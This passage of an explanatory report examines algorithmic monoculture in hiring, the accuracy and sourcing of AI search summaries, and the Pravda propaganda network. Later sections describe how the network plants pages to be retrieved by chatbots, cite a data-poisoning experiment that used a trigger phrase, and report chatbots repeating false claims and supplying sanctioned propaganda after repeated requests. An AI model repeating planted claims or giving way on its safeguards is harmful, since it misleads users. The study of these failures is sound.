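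To see whether ordinary hiring has the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants who got no reply from any company matched what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and separate employers would probably reject some of the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality in their own data, so they can't say how many of the people with no recommendation would have done the jobs well. Those data also come from games, which may not resemble the résumé screening that language models do.

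The records also showed that averages can hide concentrated failure, as the effective number of independent sources can. US regulators investigate when a group's selection rate falls below four fifths of the most successful group's rate and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Across all positions combined, no racial group fell below that threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, Black applicants fell below it in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a tool that looks fair on average because it often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

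### If the number of jobs is fixed

Peng and Garg (2023) object in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that the exclusion argument leaves out the number of jobs. If 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs and firms fill them all, 500 people do not get one, whatever algorithms the firms use.

In their model, each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a cut-off, and applicants accept the offer they like best. Under monoculture, an applicant has one score that counts at every firm, while under polyculture each firm scores applicants separately and one high score is enough to get an offer. With the same cut-off, more people would get offers under polyculture. But the number of jobs is fixed, so the cut-off has to be higher there, and the same number of people end up without a job in both cases.

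Applicants who get a job do better under monoculture. Anyone above the cut-off at one firm is above it at all of them and can choose any, whereas under polyculture many people have to accept a firm further down their list. Firms do worse, because a single score contains the same errors however many of them use it. With many independent scores, an excellent applicant is very likely to get a high one somewhere, and as the number of firms grows, the market comes closer to hiring only the best people. Under monoculture, more of the people left without a job are strong applicants whom the shared algorithm underrated. For some strong applicants, monoculture raises both the chance of getting their favourite job and the risk of getting none.

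Peng and Garg's result for firms depends on very large scoring errors being rare. If they are common, an applicant's highest score mostly reflects luck. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that polyculture then chooses people more or less at random. Polyculture also favours people with the means to apply widely, because each application gets them another independent score, whereas under monoculture the score would be the same.

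When Kim and colleagues gave each firm in their simulation a single job to fill, the results mostly supported this theory. Applicants got jobs they liked more when all firms used the same model. In that case, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. Among the arrangements that used models, firms made the worst hires when they all used one randomly chosen model. They made the best hires when they used the newest model from each of several companies, because those models' accuracy mattered more than their tendency to make more similar errors than a random selection did.

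### Does the exclusion objection survive?

Raghavan, who helped prove the 2021 theorem, and the philosopher Brian Hedden now argue that the exclusion objection fails. Under monoculture, a second firm may hire someone whom the first passed over, because the first firm's top choice is no longer available. In their example with three candidates, two firms and completely random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

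One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a social group than all 90 algorithms are, but under polyculture a person can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. If each of 90 firms has a different favourite, someone whom all of them rank second gets nothing. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that whether a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If every algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, monoculture is worse for groups. If none does, only polyculture can still leave out an entire group by accident. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

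The same person can be excluded year after year even when firms rank candidates differently. Suppose two firms rank three candidates in opposite orders, so that each hires its own favourite and the middle candidate gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, the same person still misses out. Under monoculture, both firms use the same ranking, so the person left without a job changes whenever the bottom-ranked candidate changes.

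Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an opportunity. Creel argues that a person has a chance at a job only if a human considers the application, and a monoculture of screening tools clearly reduces the number of people who get that chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that consideration is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement. They also acknowledge that the number of jobs filled is only approximately fixed, since some jobs may stay empty if firms all pursue the same few candidates. The pymetrics records can't settle this, because they show only who passed the screening.

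### How much firms can lose

Hedden and Raghavan also rely on a limit to how much firms can lose. Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 theorem), Sinanaj and Tardos calculated this limit in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). Their model has any number of firms, each choosing from a range of shared and private sources of advice. The price of anarchy is the best total quality the firms could achieve with those sources, divided by the total in the worst outcome in which no firm would want to change its choice. The paper proves that this ratio is never more than 2, so self-interested choices lose at most half of the achievable value. In the example with three candidates, the ratio is 1.02.

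The proof compares the people firms hire in the best arrangement with those they hire when each acts in its own interest. In the second case, an earlier firm will already have hired some of the people from the best arrangement. If those people account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the self-interested firms have that half. Otherwise, at least half of the value lies in people who are still available. Any firm could switch to the advice it would use in the best arrangement and expect to do at least as well as hiring those people. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

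The guarantee requires each source of advice to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that common statistical models of ranking meet this condition, but a tool with a systematic bias may not. If a tool can be up to twice as likely to get a pair wrong as right, the limit rises from 2 to 5. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The guarantee is therefore weakest for biased tools, which are what critics of exclusion worry about most. The limit also covers only the quality of the people hired, not the harm to those who miss out.

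Hedden and Raghavan also argue that monoculture need not use less information than polyculture, because every firm could use the same ensemble, which combines several algorithms' answers into one. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates in which each firm's estimate of a candidate contained its own random error. An ensemble that gave every firm the average of all the estimates led to better hires in every case than polyculture, where each firm used its own estimate, though polyculture came close. Hires were worst when all firms shared a single estimate. The ensemble uses all the available information for every decision, whereas each firm under polyculture uses only its own.

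This works only if somebody collects the separate estimates. An ensemble that reproduced the judgement of hundreds of hiring managers would need estimates from all of them, which could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that competition would help, since a firm gains an advantage by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. That gives firms a reason to seek out new information, but the shared algorithm may still not include it.

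### Too little exploration

Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection the most compelling, that a monoculture may stop trying options it has little data on. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing the profile. The platform then gets no further evidence that could correct its mistake.

Computer scientists study this problem by imagining a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it. Hedden and Raghavan modeled a version in which people choose in turn between two options. They simulated it with 1,000 people, who either all shared one record of results (monoculture) or belonged to groups that each kept their own (polyculture). Everyone saw the results of the same few initial trials. At the end, an observer combined all the results and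 picked the option that had done better.

The observer picked the worse option more often under monoculture, however many initial trials there were, and made fewer mistakes when there were more groups. Hedden and Raghavan prove that separate groups have a long-run advantage whatever the two options' chances of success are. This is because people keep choosing the worse option after a lucky run, so its record falls back towards its true chance of success, but they stop choosing the better option after an unlucky run, so its poor record stays as it is.

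Suppose bad luck leads any one group to abandon the better option for good 10% of the time. If everyone shares one record, the whole society abandons it 10% of the time. With five separate records, all five groups abandon it only one time in 100,000. In both cases, a tenth of people on average end up with the worse option, but with separate records, at least one group's results almost always reveal the mistake. The other groups benefit only if they hear about those results, a step the observer performs in the simulation.

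A monoculture could in principle explore on purpose. One well-known method ranks options by an optimistic estimate of their quality, which boosts those with little evidence. Users have little reason to want this, because someone buying a car doesn't want one that is probably worse just so that later buyers can learn from it. Even so, Google, Netflix and LinkedIn sometimes show results they expect to be worse in order to learn about them. This is one reason Hedden and Raghavan don't consider the objection decisive.

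Hiring forces some exploration, because two firms can't employ the same person at the same time. Most firms have to go further down a shared list, and so learn about people who aren't at the top. Hedden and Raghavan tested this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, in which every firm learned how all the hires had performed. Firms that began with separate information still did better than firms that began with the same information. An ensemble that combined all the initial information hired the best performers, and identified the strongest candidates about as well as the firms that began with separate information.

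### Jobs are scarce and beliefs are not

The loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem disappears when people want information instead of employees, because one reader's answer takes nothing away from another's. Suppose the two firms choosing among three candidates were two readers who only wanted to know which candidate was best. Each would be right two thirds of the time with private tools and 70% of the time with the shared tool, so both would gain from sharing. However, they would both be wrong at once 30% of the time with the shared tool, compared with 11% with private tools.

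The main reply to the exclusion argument doesn't carry over either. Employers with 500 jobs to fill will hire 500 people whichever algorithm they use, but the number of people who can be misinformed isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this limit and use film awards as an example. Every jury can choose the same actor, so juries that shared a ranking would leave out more actors than juries with separate rankings. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to reduce the effect, because few people would watch a ceremony whose winner they already knew.

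Websites and authors compete for limited space in AI-written answers, which makes them look more like job applicants. But a firm that hires someone takes that person out of the market, whereas a page that one assistant cites remains available to the others, so they can all cite the same few sources.

The exploration argument applies much more directly, since any number of people can make the same choice in the two-option model, just as any number can accept the same answer from an assistant. If every assistant recommends the same remedy for back pain, few people will try the alternative, and little new evidence about it will appear. The strength of this effect depends on whether people's experiences influence later answers. A model doesn't automatically learn from what happens to each person who follows its advice, but an assistant that uses retrieval draws on current reviews and articles,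 which will mostly cover the remedies people have tried.

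## Search: AI summaries and chat assistants

An assistant that uses retrieval draws on other people's pages, but its user mostly sees the answer and not the pages. The largest example is Google's AI Overviews, which reach 2.5 billion users a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). Google shows Overviews by default, whereas people choose to open a chatbot. Chat assistants reach fewer people for news. About 7% of online news consumers get news from them, and up to 15% of those under 25, according to figures in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, the association of Europe's public broadcasters.

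### From ten pages to one answer

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes how Google produces an Overview. Google's software first decides whether to show one for a query. Google says it does so where a summary adds something to the ordinary results and where it has high confidence in the answer, but it doesn't publish the criteria. The software then retrieves web pages using Google's ranking system and its database of facts, the Knowledge Graph. A custom version of Gemini writes a summary from this material, and Google shows links to web pages with the summary as evidence.

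An error at any of these steps reaches the reader as a finished answer. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google search for the winner of the December 2025 boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, made hours before the fight. The Overview named Paul. Of the several pages it linked to, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained that claim. An Overview can also find the right page and misreport it. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald, describes one that linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, yet stated that there was no record of his induction.

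A page of ordinary results lets readers see when sources disagree. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems, including Overviews, in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*. In one test, they asked questions with only "yes", "no" or mixed answers and labelled each of Google's top ten results separately. All ten had the same label for only 16% of questions, whereas each AI system combined its sources into one answer. The 16% figure overstates the disagreement, because a "mixed" result next to a "yes" counts as a difference even if the two pages don't conflict.

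How often readers get this single answer depends on what they type. Grossman and colleagues found Overviews for 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries and for 93.8% of questions about individual US politicians. Agnoli and colleagues found them for 96.4% of the health questions they tested. Xu and colleagues searched for topics that were trending on Google and got an Overview 13.7% of the time, but 64.7% of the time when the query was a question.

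Readers can still scroll past an Overview and check other pages, but fewer do. In a randomised experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite, Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied with their searches. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) uses this result to argue that Google takes publishers' traffic and gives users nothing in return. The drop in clicks also means that fewer people see pages that might contradict a wrong summary.

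### How accurate the summaries are

In the best-known accuracy test, done for The New York Times, the startup Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers that OpenAI compiled to test models. Oumi's software ran 4,326 searches and took a screenshot of each Overview. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the answer was correct, and an Oumi model judged whether the linked pages supported each statement. Oumi's staff checked a small sample of both models' judgements by hand. In October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the Overviews, 85% were correct, and in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3, 91% were.

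In one of the errors, the Overview said Bob Marley's house became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. The Overview's three links led to a Facebook post that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Oumi replied that Google has its own corrected version of the test, and that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. This answers the objection about wrong answers, but not the one about how people actually search. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so they are harder than ordinary searches. The Times estimated that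 Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate is probably too high, because it applies the error rate from these hard questions to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, many of which show no Overview.

The Decoder also points out that Oumi didn't test how often people would have found the right answer from ordinary results, so it's unclear from the 91% figure whether Overviews leave people better or worse informed. If people who read the ordinary results were right 85% of the time, Overviews would reduce the total number of mistakes. They could still make the remaining mistakes more alike, because people who click on different pages can end up with different wrong answers, or with the right one.

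Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade the AI Overviews against checklists that physicians had written for each question. For 2,065 questions, the checklist named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made at least one such claim. Most of the lost marks, however, were for omissions. When a question described an emergency, 94.9% of Overviews referred the user to care with the right urgency. The questions were much longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words, but the main results held for the shorter ones. The study didn't grade the answers in ordinary search results for comparison.

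### What the links are worth

In Oumi's test, accuracy improved from October to February, but the share of correct answers that their links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Only 39% of the February Overviews were both correct and fully supported. This standard is strict because one unsupported aside makes the whole Overview fail. When Oumi counted individual claims instead of whole answers, the links supported 67% of them.

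Other studies give very different figures. Xu and colleagues split more than 7,000 Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the linked pages supported 89% of them. Another 7% did not appear in the pages, 2.7% were contradicted by them, and on 1.4% the pages conflicted with one another. Xu and colleagues didn't collect social media posts, and if every claim that could have come from such posts did, the unsupported share would fall from 11% to about 5%. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the links supported 56.7% of the cited statements about health, after correcting for a checking model that was stricter than people. The three studies used different questions and different AI judges, so the gap between their figures is weak evidence that Overviews are more reliable on some topics than others.

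Agnoli and colleagues also found that overviews whose links supported them were no more accurate than the others. Overviews with no links scored 40.4% on the physicians' checklists for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with links. One possible explanation is that Gemini writes mostly from what it learned in training and adds the links afterwards. Another is that the linked pages are out of date or don't contain the consensus advice. Agnoli and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, because that would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

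If Gemini's training determines most of the answer, an AI Overview and another product that runs on Gemini could repeat the same mistake while linking to entirely different pages. Someone cross-checking the two would see links that look like independent evidence but are not.

### Which pages the summaries use

Google's products link to different pages. Grossman and colleagues gave 11,500 queries to ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and Gemini with search switched on. They measured the overlap between two lists of pages by dividing the number of pages on both lists by the total number of distinct pages. Two lists of ten pages that share three have an overlap of 3/17, or 0.18. For comparison, they ran 100 of the queries twice on each system.

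| Lists compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, same query twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, same query twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, same query twice | 0.46 |
| AI Overviews and ordinary search | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary search | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |

Overviews and Gemini overlapped the least, although Gemini generates the Overviews. Ordinary search results can also have little overlap. On a related measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, ordinary results from Google and Bing overlapped even less than Google's ordinary results did with either of its AI products.

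AI search also uses lower-ranked websites. In 4,706 queries on subjects from politics to shopping, Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the websites behind an average Overview were outside Google's top ten results, and 27% were outside the top hundred. Xu and colleagues found that the ten most frequent websites received 30% of all links in Overviews, compared with 55% of the links on ordinary first pages. A mistake on one popular website should therefore affect fewer Overviews than the ordinary results would suggest, unless other sites have copied it.

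Whether the pages that AI Overviews link to are better than ordinary search results depends on the comparison. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using ratings that combine expert and public judgements. Websites in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the whole first page of ordinary results, where about half the links led to social media. But the first three ordinary results, which people are most likely to read, scored slightly higher than the Overviews' links. For health topics, Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews linked more often to commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less often to government and academic sites, though the difference in measured quality was small. Grossman and colleagues found that Overviews favour Google's own sites, including YouTube.

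At least 21 large publishers and journals, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, never appeared among Gemini's links in Grossman and colleagues' tests, because they block the crawler that Google uses to collect pages for Gemini. The block doesn't apply to Overviews, so someone who checks an Overview against Gemini is comparing it with an answer that can't draw on those publishers' pages.

### How many different claims people meet

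Different pages can contain the same claims, so counting pages doesn't show how varied the information is. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted claims instead. They tested 27 models, made by Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, on 155 topics such as nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. For each topic, they gave every model 200 requests adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered each request once from memory and once with retrieval. Another model split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and software grouped claims that meant the same thing.

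They put two claims in the same group only if each followed from the other. They didn't group claims by similarity of wording, as *Artificial Hivemind* did with whole answers, because that method can confuse opposites. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a similarity of 0.94.

To turn the groups into a measure of epistemic diversity, the variety of distinct factual claims that people can meet when they ask about a topic, Wright and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to measure the variety of species. If p is the share of all claims that belong to a given group, the Hill-Shannon diversity is

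exp(−Σ p ln p)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose two models each make 100 claims about the Berlin Wall, and in both cases these come down to four distinct claims. If the first model makes each claim 25 times, its diversity is 4. If the second makes one claim 85 times and the other three 5 times each, its diversity is about 1.8, so it is only as varied as a model with 1.8 equally common claims. The measure resembles the effective number of independent sources, but it counts claims and takes no account of whether they are true. A web page full of errors would raise the score.

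For comparison, Wright and colleagues searched Google for the name of each topic and analysed the top 40 pages. These had an average diversity of 3,110, while GPT-5, the most varied model, reached 2,621, or about 16% less. (The paper gives the gap as 18.6%, which is roughly how much higher the search score is than GPT-5's.) The researchers consider the search score an underestimate because 40 pages contain only a small part of what the web has on a topic.

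Retrieval raised diversity by about 657 points, from an average of 940 without it. Newer models were more varied than older ones for three of the four developers, with Alibaba's Qwen the exception. Large models were less varied than small ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text and so concentrate on its most common claims. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also make more similar mistakes. However, GPT-5 is capable and still relatively varied.

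In the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), Wright describes the models' answers as "more uniform information than a simple Google search". That is true when the answers are compared with all 40 web pages from the search, but few people read that many, and GPT-5 and the best models with retrieval came close to the diversity of the top 20. The study measured the range of claims available to a whole population that asks about the same topic in different ways. That is the right comparison for a society, but it is less informative about any one reader, and the study did not compare a person who reads a single answer with one who reads two or three pages.

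Kirsten and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but the study counted broad concepts in single answers, and an AI answer can cover the same subjects as ten web pages while making fewer different claims about them. They had a model list the main concepts in each set of search results, and found that the AI systems covered 71% to 78% of them on average. Google's ordinary results covered 78%, even though the study used only their titles and the short extracts that Google displays. The first five ordinary results were usually enough to reach a high score. Ordinary search did better on vague queries such as "what is an example of inequality?", where it covered 67% of the concepts, compared with 55% for Overviews.

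Wright and colleagues also compared the most varied model from each developer and found that the models' claims differed a good deal, which suggests that asking several models widens the range of claims. But the largest differences were between the models and the search results. Retrieval also helped some countries more than others. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, and the topics with the most varied search results, including American topics, improved most. For five of the eight other countries they could test, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly better than Wikipedia in the local language.

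### When the same question gets a different answer

AI search can also give one person different answers to the same question. When Kirsten and colleagues asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, the Overview answered no, then yes five minutes later. Depending on which of the five AI systems they used, 9% to 27% of answers to such questions switched between yes, no and mixed within five minutes, even with randomness set to its lowest level where users can change it. The pages used in Overviews also changed, with only 18% the same two months apart, compared with 45% for ordinary results.

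Repeated answers from one system can vary, but they aren't independent second opinions. Suppose an assistant always answers 90% of questions correctly and gets the other 10% wrong four times out of five, so it is wrong 8% of the time. Two independent sources with that error rate would both be wrong on 0.64% of questions, but two answers from this assistant would both be wrong on 6.4%. Someone who gets a wrong answer and asks again would get another wrong one 80% of the time.

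Variation in the assistant's answers helps a society more than it helps a single user, because if many people ask the assistant that tenth question, about a fifth of them will get the right answer.

### Whether assistants fail on the same questions

Most of these studies measure how often a product is wrong, not whether different assistants get the same questions wrong. Oumi, Agnoli and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues each tested only Overviews. Kirsten and colleagues put the same questions to several systems but mainly compared their sources, topic coverage and stability.

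The closest study is by the EBU and the BBC, which put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

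Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about twice as many as Copilot (37%), ChatGPT (36%) and Perplexity (30%). Poor sourcing accounted for nearly all of that gap. The four had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%. Sourcing may have looked worse than it would for an ordinary user, because each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers.

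The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and in its own results the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. The comparison is approximate because the two rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers, and the first used paid versions of some assistants. Newer models have since replaced the models tested in both rounds.

The results for individual questions are better evidence of shared mistakes than similar accuracy rates, which assistants can have while making different mistakes. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. As on the multiple-choice tests, part of any overlap arises because some questions are harder than others. Answers on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had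 a significant issue 47% of the time, but the toll kept changing, and a newspaper reader could easily have had an outdated figure too.

In late May 2025, assistants from three companies, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, all named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. All three models had presumably finished training while Francis was alive, so they shared an outdated fact that retrieval should have corrected. Retrieval can fail in different ways. ChatGPT linked to an unrelated Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. In Kirsten and colleagues' tests, a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search looked at fewer than one page per question on average. Shortly after the boxer Ricky Hatton died, it reported that he was alive.

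Many readers would notice an error about the Pope, but fewer would notice that ChatGPT also named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after he had left the post, or that Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one. A reader who checked with a second assistant whose training ended at about the same time could easily get the same wrong answer.

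## Planted stories and sudden model changes that reach many channels at once

The assistants that still named Francis as Pope gave the same outdated answer by accident. A single deliberate act can also spread the same error to many people. A propagandist can publish false pages that several companies' assistants retrieve, and a company that runs a model can change it overnight for everyone who uses it.

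### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt at planting content is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the sites published about 3.6 million articles in 2024.

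Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspects that the network publishes for search engines and AI models instead of people. Nobody has proved this, but John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow whose made-up stories the network has spread, told a conference in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

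The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in 2025, but its Pravda network kept publishing. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, follows one story from 3 February 2026. Twenty of the network's sites and nine Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's President Zelensky had told the Belgian prime minister by phone that the front was close to collapse. The posts cited an article from Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, which probably never happened. Counting the twenty sites as twenty confirmations would be correlation neglect, which means treating reports that share one origin as separate evidence.

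### How the pages reach chatbots

Planted stories reach chatbots more quickly through retrieval, when the chatbot searches the web. Viginum found that the network uses search engine optimisation, techniques for moving pages up the search results, so a chatbot may find the network's pages within hours of publication. A company can keep its chatbot from using these pages by blocking the sites.

Planted stories can also reach models more slowly, through training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found pages from the Pravda network and from RT in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use as training data. In some cases, a major open-weight model reproduced such content almost word for word. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Teaching a model a false claim is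 probably harder, because the training data may also contain many pages that contradict it.

According to DFRLab, only a full retraining removes harmful content that a model has already learned. Developers can also filter the data before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose training data left out the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. Its developers knew of no earlier model that had done this. NewsGuard points out that such filters are limited because the network keeps adding new domains and the same false claims remain on the sites it copies from.

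The network's pages can also reach readers through other reference works. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that linked to the network's pages.

### A third of answers, or a twentieth

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, which is built into the social media platform X. Analysts tried three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and an attempt to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Ukraine had never banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, but when NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned it, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

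NewsGuard's audit shows that all ten chatbots repeated some of the network's claims, but not whether they tended to repeat the same ones, because NewsGuard didn't publish results for each chatbot. If each chatbot had repeated a false claim on a random third of the prompts, six or more would still have failed together by chance on about 8% of prompts, or three or four of the 45.

It is also unclear how many of the false answers came from the network. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to its false stories, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a false claim did not. Some of these came from the two chatbots that never show sources. Others may have drawn on the state media that the network copies.

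Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, repeating each one eight times per chatbot. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. In about two thirds of those 34, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation. In most of the others, it presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

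Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. None of the 96 answers to their three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, cited the network. All 34 citations appeared in answers to the other ten questions, five of which reused NewsGuard's claims and five of which asked about details found only in the network's stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. If the network had shaped the models by flooding the web, they argue, its pages should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims.

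This is a good argument against the idea that the network has changed what models say about the war in general, but it is less reassuring about obscure topics. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids even if it doesn't aim at them, and when reliable sources ignore a topic, the same gap affects every product that searches the web.

Even so, the products failed in different ways. Copilot cited the network in 28 of its 104 answers, while ChatGPT never did. Both rely on OpenAI's models, so the difference probably comes from how they search. Gemini never cited the network either, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Blocking the network's sites would therefore not have prevented most of these answers in this test.

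### Why the test design matters so much

NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Alyukov and colleagues asked, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and requested a yes or no. NewsGuard's question implies that the ban happened, so a chatbot has to contradict the user to answer correctly. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not clearly distinguishing between repeating a claim and flagging it.

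In *Talking points*, a study for the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war to four chatbots in five languages and counted the answers that cited outlets linked to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view, so the overall result depends on which questions researchers choose. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

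A 2026 study by the British think tank Demos tested AI models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions. Few reliable sources would discuss these claims, one of which was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that models from all five companies tested cited the group favourably. Of the 3,000 answers, 16.6% treated the group's material as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed it, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI replied that the model tested was available only to developers and that the company had since retired it. The French company Mistral said its raw model lacked the checks in its finished assistant.

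| Test | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims, with neutral, leading and hostile prompts | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | False claims as yes-or-no questions | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Neutral, biased and hostile questions about the war | Citing a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
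| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned group | Serving the group's interests | 17% |

These figures don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to encounter propaganda. That depends on how often people ask leading questions or questions about obscure topics, and AI companies don't publish that data. Traffic gives a rough idea of scale. Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, according to Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026). That is small next to RT's own audience, but it leaves out people who read an answer without clicking.

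In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, asked six chatbots directly for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets that the EU has banned. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied headlines, links and excerpts, and didn't consistently mention the sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Gemini and Mistral's assistant, Vibe, resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Meta AI refused.

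RSF's test shows that five companies' products had the same gap in their safeguards, and that the gap was avoidable, since Meta had closed it. The test gives little evidence about whether propaganda misleads people who ask ordinary questions, because people who ask for RT by name know what they are getting.

### The update that flattered everyone

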